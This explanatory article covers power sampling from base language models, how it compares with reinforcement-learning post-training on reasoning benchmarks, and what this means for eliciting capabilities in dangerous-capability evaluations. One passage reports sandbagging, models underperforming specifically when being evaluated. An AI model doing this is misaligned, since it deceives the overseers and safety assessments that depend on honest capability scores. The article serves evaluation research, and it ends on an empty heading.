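# What power sampling from base models implies for capability elicitation and dangerous-capability assessment

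## Base models, post-training and tests for dangerous capabilities

Power sampling generates text from a language model by drawing whole passages in proportion to the model's probability for them raised to a power greater than one, which makes likely passages even more likely. In October 2025, Karan and Du reported in *Reasoning with Sampling* that this method brought the reasoning scores of models without reinforcement learning close to those of models trained with it, and above them on some tasks, with no change to the models' weights.

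The result matters beyond mathematics because scores on tests for dangerous capabilities also depend on how the tester gets answers from the model. AI companies and government institutes use these tests to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and the scores influence decisions about release.

### How a base model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the next one. It learns to do this in pretraining, when developers feed it an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal parameters, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model that results, before any further tuning, is called a base model. A base model continues the text it is given. It may follow a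 question with an answer or with more questions, since questions in its training text often appeared on exam sheets.

The chain rule of probability turns next-token probabilities into a probability for a whole sequence:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the first token of a three-token answer has probability 0.5, the second has 0.4 given the first, and the third has 0.9 given both. The whole answer has probability 0.18. A worked solution to a mathematics problem runs to hundreds or thousands of tokens, so its probability is tiny, but we can still tell which of two solutions is more likely. This probability measures how well a text fits the patterns of the training data, not how likely the answer is to be right. Power sampling is interesting largely because of how closely the two are correlated.

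To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's next-token probabilities, appends it, and repeats. By the chain rule, the probability of generating a given sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Most users adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, written τ. The program raises each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while a temperature of 0.5 changes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, the process approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

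Greedy decoding can miss the most likely sequence. Suppose the most likely first token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.5, while the second most likely token has probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding produces the first sequence, which has probability 0.30, even though the second has probability 0.36. Lowering the temperature has the same limitation because it sharpens the distribution one token at a time, whereas power sampling applies its exponent to the probability of the whole sequence.

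These settings change test scores. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) gives results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. Greedy decoding scored 13.33%, and sampling at temperature 0.6 averaged 9.58% over eight runs. That is four problems solved versus an average of just under three, a gap too small to support much of a conclusion. Still, the same weights produced two scores, and neither is obviously the model's "real" one.

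### What post-training changes

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is probably the fullest public record of the process. It covers a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and comes with the data and intermediate versions for each stage. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to build, roughly 47 for the base model and nine for post-training.

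Post-training there has three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue next-token training on pairs of prompts and good responses to teach the model to follow instructions. The second is preference training, which uses pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. The third is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An older technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores responses with a second model trained on human judgements. RLVR replaces that model with "a deterministic rule-based verifier" (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026), a program that checks whether the final number is correct or whether the code passes its tests.

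The steps have different purposes. Safety tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests, is meant to change behaviour. A base model might continue a request for a dangerous laboratory protocol, whereas the tuned model should turn it down. RLVR is meant to raise ability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to improve performance where factual correctness counts, as in mathematics and code. Whether RLVR gives a model new abilities is disputed, and the way its most common algorithm works shows why.

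That algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each training problem, the model writes a group of answers, perhaps eight, and the verifier scores each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets an adjusted score of about +2.6 and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. Training makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every adjusted score is zero and the problem contributes little or nothing to training. Zhou (2026) calculates in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that when the model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer.

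So GRPO learns mostly from answers the model could already produce occasionally. Some researchers therefore suspect that reinforcement learning mainly makes a base model's better answers more frequent, an idea known as "distribution sharpening". Karan and Du reasoned that, if this is true, it should be possible to write down the sharpened distribution and sample from it directly, without training.

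In this literature, a base model is one that has not yet gone through post-training proper, but it may already have been trained on instructions and worked solutions. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and worked reasoning into the last part of base training to prepare the model for post-training. They also point out that the leading open work on RLVR starts from models whose makers have not disclosed their pretraining data.

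### One attempt and many attempts

The dispute depends on the difference between two measures, pass@1 and pass@k. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves with a single attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves with at least one of k attempts. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p = 0.02, the chance of success is 2% with one attempt, 73% with 64 and above 99% with 256.

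Suppose a hypothetical test has two problems. Before post-training, the model solves the first problem in 50% of attempts and the second in 2%. After post-training, it nearly always solves the first but never solves the second.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.02 | 26% | 99.7% |
| After training | 0.95 | 0.00 | 47.5% | 50% |

Post-training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Zhou found a pattern of this kind after training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition mathematics. The drop in pass@256 came from problems that the base model solved less than a tenth of the time but had a fair chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts.

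In practice nobody knows p, so testers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include at least one correct answer. With two correct answers in ten, pass@5 is 78%.

Papers disagree about how well pass@k measures ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses it to find the limit of what a model can solve, arguing that greedy decoding and averages over samples show only typical performance. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) objects that guessing will hit a numerical answer with enough attempts, and proposes also setting a minimum level of reliability. The objection is strong for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing gets a given problem right within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. In practice, many attempts help a user only if something can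 pick out the correct one. Pass@1 does not require this selection, which is why Karan and Du's claim about single attempts drew more notice than another pass@k curve would have.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation feeds a decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines dangerous capability as a model's power to move an adversary along a "misuse path". It splits the path into what hazardous knowledge the model discloses, how well its refusals hold under pressure, and how usable its output is once it complies. It separates these because a model can have hazardous knowledge and still refuse to disclose it.

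Tests for dangerous capabilities usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and sabotage by the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes several biology tests. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen; Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, against an expert average of 0.221. It did much worse on a task about designing DNA that evades screening by gene-synthesis companies, meeting all criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Specialists also worked through attack scenarios with the model and rated how much it helped them.

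Developers use thresholds to decide how to act on such results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. It sets a higher threshold for models that could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. For models over the first threshold, the policy calls for filtering requests and answers, vetting users who get exemptions, continually testing for ways around the filters, and protecting the weights from theft. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as over the first threshold and judged, with some uncertainty, that it was below the second. It then released the same weights as Claude Fable 5.1, with strict filters for the public, and as Mythos 5.1, with looser filters for vetted users.

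Other developers and governments reason similarly. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from an international conference, describes consequential development and deployment decisions as "predicated on" risk assessments of this sort. GovAI, a British research institute, writes in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks have also served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. A convincing low score would have been a reason to leave those safeguards off, so it matters what makes a low score convincing.

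### Why a low score is ambiguous

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, reports two scores from the testing firm Vals AI for Claude Fable 5, an earlier public model from Anthropic. The test was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and a filter in front of the model had stopped many of them. The score was 93.18% when Vals AI sent the stopped questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and 55.56% when it marked them as failures.

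The blocked questions never reached Fable 5, so the 55.56% score is no evidence of how it would have done on them. The high score isn't either, because a different model answered them. Someone who saw only the low score could wrongly conclude that it shows Fable 5 is mediocre at science. A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the test failed to draw it out.

Capability elicitation is the work of drawing out what a model can do, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the recorded score and the score that stronger elicitation would have produced. Refusals are the best-known cause of this gap. Anthropic found that several of its biology tests for Mythos 5.1 were prone to refusals, so it took the scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the safeguards, which still refused occasionally. Poor prompts and missing tools can also lower a score. Bengio and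 colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed specifically when they were being evaluated, a behaviour known as sandbagging.

A high score on a sound test therefore shows that the model can do the task, while a low score shows only that it did not do it under those conditions. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) makes the general point that testing behaviour gives a lower bound on capability, but no upper bound unless the model cooperates. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that developers should publish their results as lower bounds, together with the test conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls a capability claim without its elicitation method "just a claim about a testing configuration".

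A base model's score under ordinary sampling may understate what the model can do. Base models have had no safety tuning, so trained refusals cannot explain a poor result, but the choice of sampler might. If changing the sampler can produce much of the rise seen after RLVR without changing the weights, then the base model's low score is weak evidence that it lacked the capability, and the rise is not a reliable measure of what training added.

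## What power sampling recovered from base models

Power sampling starts from a distribution that anyone who can read a base model's probabilities can write down. Let p(x) be the probability that the model assigns to a complete answer x to some prompt. The power distribution with exponent α is

π(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(y)^α

where the sum runs over every possible sequence y. With α = 1 this is the base model unchanged. With α = 4, the value Karan and Du used for most of their tests, a sequence that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. As α grows without limit, the most likely sequence takes all the probability.

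Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 and spreads the other 0.7 evenly over seven wrong answers. Standard sampling is then right 30% of the time. Raising each probability to the fourth power turns 0.3 into 0.0081 and each 0.1 into 0.0001, so the correct answer's new share is 0.0081 out of 0.0088, or about 92%. This works because the correct answer was already the most likely single answer, and the wrong answers were more likely only in total. If the answer at 0.3 were wrong and the correct answer were one of those at 0.1, the chance of a correct answer would fall from 10% to about 1%.

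This example treats each answer as a single sequence, but a real model can reach the same answer through many differently worded solutions, and the exponent applies to each solution separately. If the correct answer's 0.3 probability came from thirty solutions with probability 0.01 each, while every wrong answer had just one solution, the power distribution would produce the correct answer less than once in a thousand draws. For power sampling to favor a correct answer, some individual solutions that reach it have to be likely, however common the answer is overall.

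### Why low temperature gives something else

Power sampling and low-temperature sampling weigh a candidate token's possible continuations differently. The power distribution raises the probability of each continuation to the power α and then adds up the results, while low-temperature sampling in effect adds up the probabilities first and raises the total to the power α. Compared with low-temperature sampling, power sampling therefore favors tokens with one high-probability continuation over tokens with many low-probability ones.

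*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a toy model that has to add 2 and 2. The model first either plans (probability 0.4) or guesses (probability 0.6). Planning leads to the right answer 95% of the time, and guessing 55%. Low-temperature sampling with α = 4 cuts the chance of planning to about 16%, because guessing is the more likely first step. The power distribution raises it to about 55%, because the most likely complete sequence, with probability 0.38, starts with planning. The overall chance of a right answer is 71% under standard sampling, 74% at low temperature and 86% under the power distribution.

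The effect can be large. Karan and Du consider a token whose probability splits evenly over N continuations and a rival token with only one continuation. The power distribution favours the rival if its probability is more than 1/N^(1−1/α) of the first token's. For α = 4 and N = 16, the rival needs just over an eighth of the first token's probability.

Power sampling is still closely related to low-temperature sampling. Ji and colleagues prove that the power distribution's next-token probabilities are the low-temperature probabilities multiplied by a factor that depends on the possible continuations, then rescaled to sum to one. At the last token there are no continuations left, so the two sets of probabilities are the same.

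### How the sampler works

Nobody can compute the sum in the formula, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^3000 different 600-token answers. But the sum cancels in the ratio of two sequences' power probabilities, and the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm needs only such ratios. It keeps a current sample, proposes a changed version, and switches to it with a probability that depends on the ratio.

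Karan and Du's version builds the answer in blocks:

1. Extend the answer by a block of 192 tokens, drawn from the base model at temperature 0.25.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the answer so far.
3. Keep everything before that position and generate the rest again, up to the end of the current block.
4. Switch to the new version with probability r, or with certainty if r is above 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, then go back to step 1, until the answer ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

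The quantity r in step 4 is

r = [p(new) / p(old)]^α × q(old | new) / q(new | old)

where q(new | old) is the probability that step 3 would turn the old version into the new one. The first factor favours likelier text. The second corrects for the fact that step 3 produces some versions more often than others.

If step 3 used the base model at temperature 1, the correction would cancel one of the α powers and leave r = [p(new) / p(old)]^(α−1). With α = 4, the program would always accept a version at least as likely as the current one, and would accept a version half as likely one time in eight. Accepting some less likely versions lets the program sample from the distribution instead of only searching for its most likely output.

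Karan and Du found that a temperature of 1/α, here 0.25, worked best for step 3 on reasoning tasks. At that temperature, the sampler redraws text using next-token probabilities already raised to the fourth power. The powers therefore cancel completely, and r depends only on how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were along each version. The sampler thus starts with a low-temperature draft and uses its extra steps to replace stretches where those probabilities were less concentrated.

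The theory guarantees samples from the power distribution only as the number of steps grows. Long sequences could need exponentially many steps, so ten per block is a practical compromise. Working in blocks helps because each round starts from text that has already been through the process. Karan and Du count the result as a single attempt because the program returns one answer and never uses a correct answer or an outside judge. However, it generates about nine times as many tokens as standard sampling. Ji and colleagues and *Power-SMC* (2026) describe faster samplers.

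### The scores

Karan and Du presented their results at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They tested three small models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with about 7 billion parameters each, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, with 3.8 billion. The reasoning tests were MATH500, which has 500 competition mathematics problems; HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks and requires each solution to pass all its unit tests; and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. For comparison, they trained each model with GRPO on the training problems of MATH, the collection that MATH500 is drawn from.

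| Model | Test | Standard sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 0.496 | 0.690 | 0.748 | 0.785 |
| | HumanEval | 0.329 | 0.512 | 0.573 | 0.537 |
| | GPQA | 0.278 | 0.353 | 0.389 | 0.399 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 0.498 | 0.628 | 0.706 | 0.740 |
| | HumanEval | 0.329 | 0.524 | 0.622 | 0.561 |
| | GPQA | 0.278 | 0.303 | 0.318 | 0.354 |
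| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 0.400 | 0.478 | 0.508 | 0.406 |
| | HumanEval | 0.213 | 0.585 | 0.732 | 0.134 |
| | GPQA | 0.273 | 0.293 | 0.364 | 0.359 |

In the first row, GRPO raised the score by 28.9 points. Power sampling raised it by 25.2 points, or 87% of that gain, without any training. Low-temperature sampling alone raised it by 19.4 points, or 67%, so only 5.8 points, a fifth of the GRPO gain, came from sharpening whole sequences instead of single tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, low temperature recovered 54% of the GRPO gain and power sampling recovered 86%. Anyone who compares only the first and third columns of scores will credit power sampling with an improvement that comes mostly from lowering the temperature, which any user of these models can already do.

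For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the remaining difference is 29 problems out of 500, or about two standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent. That would be thin evidence of a real difference by itself. However, power sampling beats low temperature in all nine rows, and its score also depends on the number of resampling steps as expected. With no resampling, the procedure is just low-temperature sampling. Karan and Du found that two steps per block raised the Qwen models' MATH500 accuracy by 3 to 4 points over none, that going from two steps to ten added at most the same amount again, and that further steps changed little. An exponent of 4 did best on MATH500, the test that also supplies the headline score. Choosing that exponent probably inflates the result only slightly, because accuracy varied little for exponents above 2.

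Low temperature does not always account for most of power sampling's gain. Ji and colleagues ran the same sampler on DeepSeek-Math-7B. On MATH500, the model scored 0.362 with standard sampling, 0.366 at a temperature of 0.25 and 0.424 with power sampling, while the version DeepSeek trained with GRPO scored 0.492. Low temperature therefore recovered 3% of the gain from GRPO, and power sampling recovered 48%. Ji and colleagues' scores for the two Qwen models match Karan and Du's to the third decimal wherever their tables overlap, so those rows are probably copied and shouldn't count as a replication.

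On HumanEval, power sampling beat GRPO for both Qwen models, by six tasks out of 164 for the mathematics model and ten for the general one. On GPQA, it answered two fewer questions correctly than GRPO for the mathematics model and seven fewer for the general one. These differences are small, and GPQA is four-option multiple choice, so standard sampling at 0.278 was barely better than guessing. The table also lists identical standard-sampling scores for the two Qwen models on both HumanEval and GPQA. This may be a coincidence or a copying error, so the size of the gains on those tests is a little less certain than on MATH500.

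Karan and Du also tested power sampling on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares responses to 805 everyday requests with those from GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model. Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 7.05% to 8.59%, compared with 7.62% for GRPO. For the Phi model, low temperature scored slightly higher than power sampling, 18.15% to 17.65%. The test matters mainly because it has no answer key, so RLVR could not have been used to train on it directly, but the differences are too small to support a strong conclusion.

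Simpler methods sometimes did well. Ji and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 16 answers to each MATH500 problem and took the most common final answer, which scored 0.789, above both power sampling and GRPO. Majority voting adds up all the solutions that reach the same answer, so it avoids the difficulty in the example of the thirty unlikely solutions. It was less useful on GPQA, where it scored 0.282 for Qwen2.5-7B, almost the same as standard sampling. Ji and colleagues also tried generating 32 answers and keeping the one the base model rated most likely. This scored 0.684 on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, no better than low-temperature sampling, so picking the likeliest of several ordinary samples evidently doesn't replace steering the answer while the model writes it.

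### Several attempts

GRPO often improves a model's first attempts but makes later ones worse, and pass@k results can indicate whether power sampling does the same. Karan and Du plotted them for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On MATH500, power sampling did better than GRPO for every k above 1. It also did better than standard sampling at small k, and the two curves met as k grew. The GPQA results were similar. On HumanEval, the GRPO model stayed ahead of the base model until k = 16. Karan and Du suspect that the loss of variety shows up later there because many different programs can pass the same tests. They lowered α to 1.67 for the HumanEval curve because it did slightly better for small k, so the sampler differs slightly from the one in the table.

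The two curves meet on MATH500, which fits the idea of sharpening. Power sampling seems mostly to have made the base model solve on its first attempt problems that it already solves at least once in several attempts. But the curves that Karan and Du published stop at 16 attempts. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has only a 28% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, so the curves give little evidence about the rare solutions that comparisons at 256 attempts detect.

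Power sampling's answers also varied more than the GRPO model's. Karan and Du scored both sets of answers with the base model. The GRPO model's answers clustered at the highest likelihoods, while those from power sampling were nearly as likely but more spread out. Ji and colleagues measured variety directly by drawing eight answers to each of 100 MATH500 problems. The share of duplicate answers was 83.3% for the GRPO model, 62.5% for their own power sampler and 58.3% for low-temperature sampling.

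This supports the view that GRPO, in this setting, mostly moved the model toward text to which it already assigned high probability. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning always works this way. In a footnote to their conference slides, Karan and Du say that the dominance of sharpening "can depend on the setting".

### What "RL-level" meant

Karan and Du trained the GRPO models in their comparison only on competition mathematics, so "outperforming RL" on HumanEval meant writing better code than a model whose reinforcement learning had included no programming tasks. The developer's own post-trained model is a stronger comparison. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives Alibaba's tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B a score of 84.8 on HumanEval, against 62.2 for power sampling and 56.1 for GRPO in Karan and Du's table. The gap is smaller in mathematics, where Alibaba's version scored 75.5 on MATH,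 against 70.6 for power sampling and 74.0 for GRPO on MATH500.

For the mathematics model, too, the share of the gain that power sampling recovers depends on whose training is taken as the standard. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Alibaba trained the model on about 2.5 million worked solutions before applying reinforcement learning, and that the resulting model scored 83.6 on MATH. Measured against that score, power sampling recovers roughly three quarters of the gain instead of 87%. The comparison is loose, since MATH500 is a subset of the full test and the prompts differ.

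The GRPO models did not reason at much greater length than the base models. Karan and Du describe long written reasoning as a defining feature of reinforcement learning, yet on MATH500 GRPO lengthened Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average answer only from 600 tokens to 671, and power sampling's answers averaged 679. So we can't tell from these experiments whether a better sampler could match a model that has learned to work through a problem over tens of thousands of tokens, checking and revising as it goes.

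The most striking results come from Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, but they are the weakest evidence about base models because Phi had already been tuned after pretraining. On HumanEval, power sampling scored 51.9 points higher than standard sampling and 59.8 points higher than GRPO. Microsoft's model card, *Phi-3.5-mini instruct (128k)*, lists supervised fine-tuning and two kinds of preference-based or reinforcement training. The result is still interesting as a case of power sampling applied to a tuned model, but it can't show which capabilities came from pretraining alone.

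The starting score is also suspiciously low. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the same model 61.5 on HumanEval, while Karan and Du got 21.3 with standard sampling. Power sampling gains about 52 points over their baseline but only about 12 over Microsoft's figure. Differences in prompts, code extraction and temperature could explain part of the discrepancy. Low-temperature sampling raised the score to 58.5 in Karan and Du's table. On MATH and GPQA, Microsoft's figures of 48.5 and 27.2 are close to what Karan and Du found with low-temperature sampling.

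The GRPO run on Phi seems to have largely failed. It raised the score on MATH500, the test closest to its training data, only from 0.400 to 0.406, and it lowered the HumanEval score from 0.213 to 0.134. Karan and Du had chosen its settings to avoid unstable training. In one of their examples, the task is to keep the strings in a list that start with a given prefix, but the GRPO model wrote code that looks for the prefix twice in a row. Outperforming this model at programming therefore doesn't show that power sampling matches what reinforcement learning can do.

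GRPO clearly worked on the remaining two models, both Qwen, but even there the size of its gain is hard to interpret. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is right. The model's accuracy on MATH500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse. Power sampling's gain of 25.2 points on the same Qwen model and test falls between the two. Almost any method that reinforces the model's existing tendencies might therefore have produced a good part of the gain that Karan and Du's sampler matched.

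One possible reason is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the reward experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems, the model improved steadily only with correct rewards. A model assigns high probability to solutions it has memorised, so power sampling would favour them too. It is unclear how much of power sampling's gain comes from memorisation, and the gains on HumanEval and GPQA would need a separate explanation.

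The base model's history also includes some reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues say that part of its pretraining data consisted of mathematical questions and answers written by an earlier Alibaba model, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, which had itself been trained with GRPO. Power sampling added no training to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so in that sense its weights could already produce the 0.748 score. But they had learned partly from the output of a model trained with the method that power sampling was supposed to replace. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* ran a cleaner test, using a different model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on AIME problems it is less likely to have seen, and found no consistent gain from power sampling.

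## Where the result holds and where it fails

By late 2026, several groups had rerun Karan and Du's experiments, tried power sampling on newer models, or compared it with more thorough reinforcement learning. Their results suggest that the gain is real but smaller than the headline figures, and depends heavily on the model, test and baseline.

### Reruns of the original experiment

*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) uses Karan and Du's sampler as a baseline for its own. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) tests Power-SMC, one of the faster samplers. Both papers evaluate Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, so their scores (in percent) can be compared with the original ones.

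| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karan and Du | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 |
| Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu | 35.9 | 62.3 | 67.4 |
| Talwar and colleagues (Power-SMC) | 39.0 | 63.1 | 70.6 |

The low-temperature scores agree to within a point, but the scores at temperature 1 differ by almost 14 points. The gain over temperature 1 therefore ranges from 21 to 32 points, depending on whose baseline we use. The gain over low temperature is five to eight points in all three rows, and this is the part of the result that has replicated well.

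The results on the other tests held up less well. On HumanEval, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu found that the original sampler beat low-temperature sampling by 2.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with almost 10 points in Karan and Du's results. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, whose 73.2% on HumanEval was the most striking number in the original table, scored 64.9% in the rerun, against 62.2% at low temperature. The rerun used an exponent of 5 on this test instead of 4. On GPQA, the gain disappeared for both Qwen2.5 models.

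### A stronger opponent

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues compared power sampling with reinforcement learning on data from which models could learn more. They trained three small base models with GRPO on DAPO-Math-17k, a large collection of competition problems, after removing those that duplicated AIME 2022 or 2023 problems. They ran Karan and Du's sampler on the same base models without GRPO training, using the original exponent of 4. Every method could write up to 8,192 tokens. The scores are percentages of problems solved in a single attempt.

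| Model | Test | Greedy | Temperature 0.6 | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH500 | 71.80 | 71.10 | 73.45 | 84.37 |
| | AIME 2024 | 16.67 | 10.00 | 9.58 | 23.13 |
| | AIME 2025 | 13.33 | 9.58 | 13.75 | 22.92 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH500 | 74.60 | 75.98 | 78.53 | 89.26 |
| | AIME 2024 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 16.67 | 26.67 |
| | AIME 2025 | 23.33 | 20.83 | 20.42 | 26.25 |
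| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH500 | 46.80 | 46.15 | 49.65 | 59.27 |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered 18%, 19% and 27% of the gain from GRPO for the three models. In Karan and Du's table, the figures for the two Qwen models are 86% and 87%.

Part of this discrepancy comes from the baseline. Karan and Du's standard sampling used temperature 1, while Zhang and colleagues used 0.6, which already does some of the sharpening. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu also tested Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH500 and got 58.5% at temperature 1 and 79.5% with Karan and Du's sampler. Their power-sampling score is within a point of Zhang and colleagues' score, but they measured a gain of 21 points, while Zhang and colleagues measured 2.55. With 58.5% as the baseline in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, power sampling would recover about 65% of the GRPO gain instead of 19%. That figure is rough because the two groups used different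 length limits and possibly different prompts.

The baseline explains only part of the discrepancy. Measured from the low-temperature scores in Karan and Du's table, power sampling still recovered 61% and 70% of what GRPO added. The rest of the discrepancy probably comes from the reinforcement learning. GRPO beat power sampling on MATH500 by three to four points for the Qwen models in the original experiment, and by 10 to 11 points here. Karan and Du's GRPO run barely lengthened the model's answers. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, the median answer during training grew from 521 tokens to 3,917, and the share without a valid final answer fell from 41% to 3%. Their model learned to write much longer answers and still complete them, and sharpening the base model did not reproduce that.

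On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent gain. Its best result, 13.75% on AIME 2025 for the smaller Qwen model, is about the same as the greedy score, and for the larger model it did worse than greedy decoding in both years. Each year has only 30 problems and greedy decoding ran once, so any single comparison is weak evidence. But GRPO beat power sampling for both models in both years, by 6 to 14 points.

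The sampler also damaged some longer answers. The share of AIME answers that never reached a final result rose from 12.2% under standard sampling to 22.4% under power sampling, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. A plausible cause is that a language model gives very high probability to a phrase it has already repeated several times, and power sampling favors high-probability text.

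Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu report a better result on AIME 2026, whose problems are newer than the models they tested. Averaged over 64 runs, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 3.2% at temperature 1, 6.4% at low temperature and 9.5% with Karan and Du's sampler. Their own sampler reached 10.3%. It restarts the answer where the model's uncertainty has just jumped, because restarting at a random point tends to change details but keep the overall approach. So power sampling can help on hard problems, but the three points that Karan and Du's sampler gained over low temperature equal about one problem in 30.

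### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

To find what other than sharpening might explain the gain from GRPO, Zhang and colleagues generated each answer with the base model and the GRPO model together. At each step, both models received the same text. If both ranked the same next token as most likely, the program sampled the token from the base model as usual. Otherwise, it used the GRPO model's choice.

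The base and GRPO models differed in their choice of token at about 4% of positions. Using the GRPO model's tokens at those positions raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.00% to 18.44%. The GRPO model scored 19.32%, so the substitution recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% interval: 77% to 109%). On MATH500, the same procedure recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for the three pairs of models.

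The small percentage understates what the GRPO model contributed. The base model continues from each borrowed token, so an early one can change everything after it. The joint answers averaged 6,217 tokens, almost as long as the GRPO model's and nearly twice as long as the base model's. The method also has to run the GRPO model at every step to find the disagreements, so it can locate the gain but can't produce it without training.

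In one control, Zhang and colleagues kept the same opening word and the same rule for spotting disagreements, but inserted the base model's most probable token at those positions. The score was 14.74%, so using the base model's top choice recovered only part of the gain. The remaining 3.7 points came from tokens that the base model ranked lower. Power sampling can pick such a token, but only when the base model assigns high enough probability to what would follow.

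The first borrowed token was always "Alright", which is how the GRPO model usually begins. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", with no other help, raised its score to 13.23%, which recovered 35% of the gain. I would not rely on the exact figure, because "Alright, I" gave only 11.61% and the base model's own score ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs.

 

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found a larger effect of the same kind. A base model scored 41.5% with no cue and 76.9% when its answer had to start with a paragraph break and the word "Okay". With ten random openings, it scored between 27% and 47%. A base model seldom produces the "Okay" opening on its own, so a sampler that favours likely text is unlikely to find it.

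Copying the GRPO model's other habits by rule did not work. The GRPO model writes "Wait" almost six times per answer, but forcing "Wait" into the base model's answers at fixed kinds of position cut the score to 4.48%. In a sample of successful joint answers to hard problems, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words. Zhang and colleagues could predict quite accurately, from the base model's uncertainty alone, where the two models' probabilities would differ most, but not which token to put there. Even so, the base model can solve many of these problems when given enough attempts. With 256 attempts it solved 61.6% of them, against 61.4% for the GRPO model.

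### What the samplers really do

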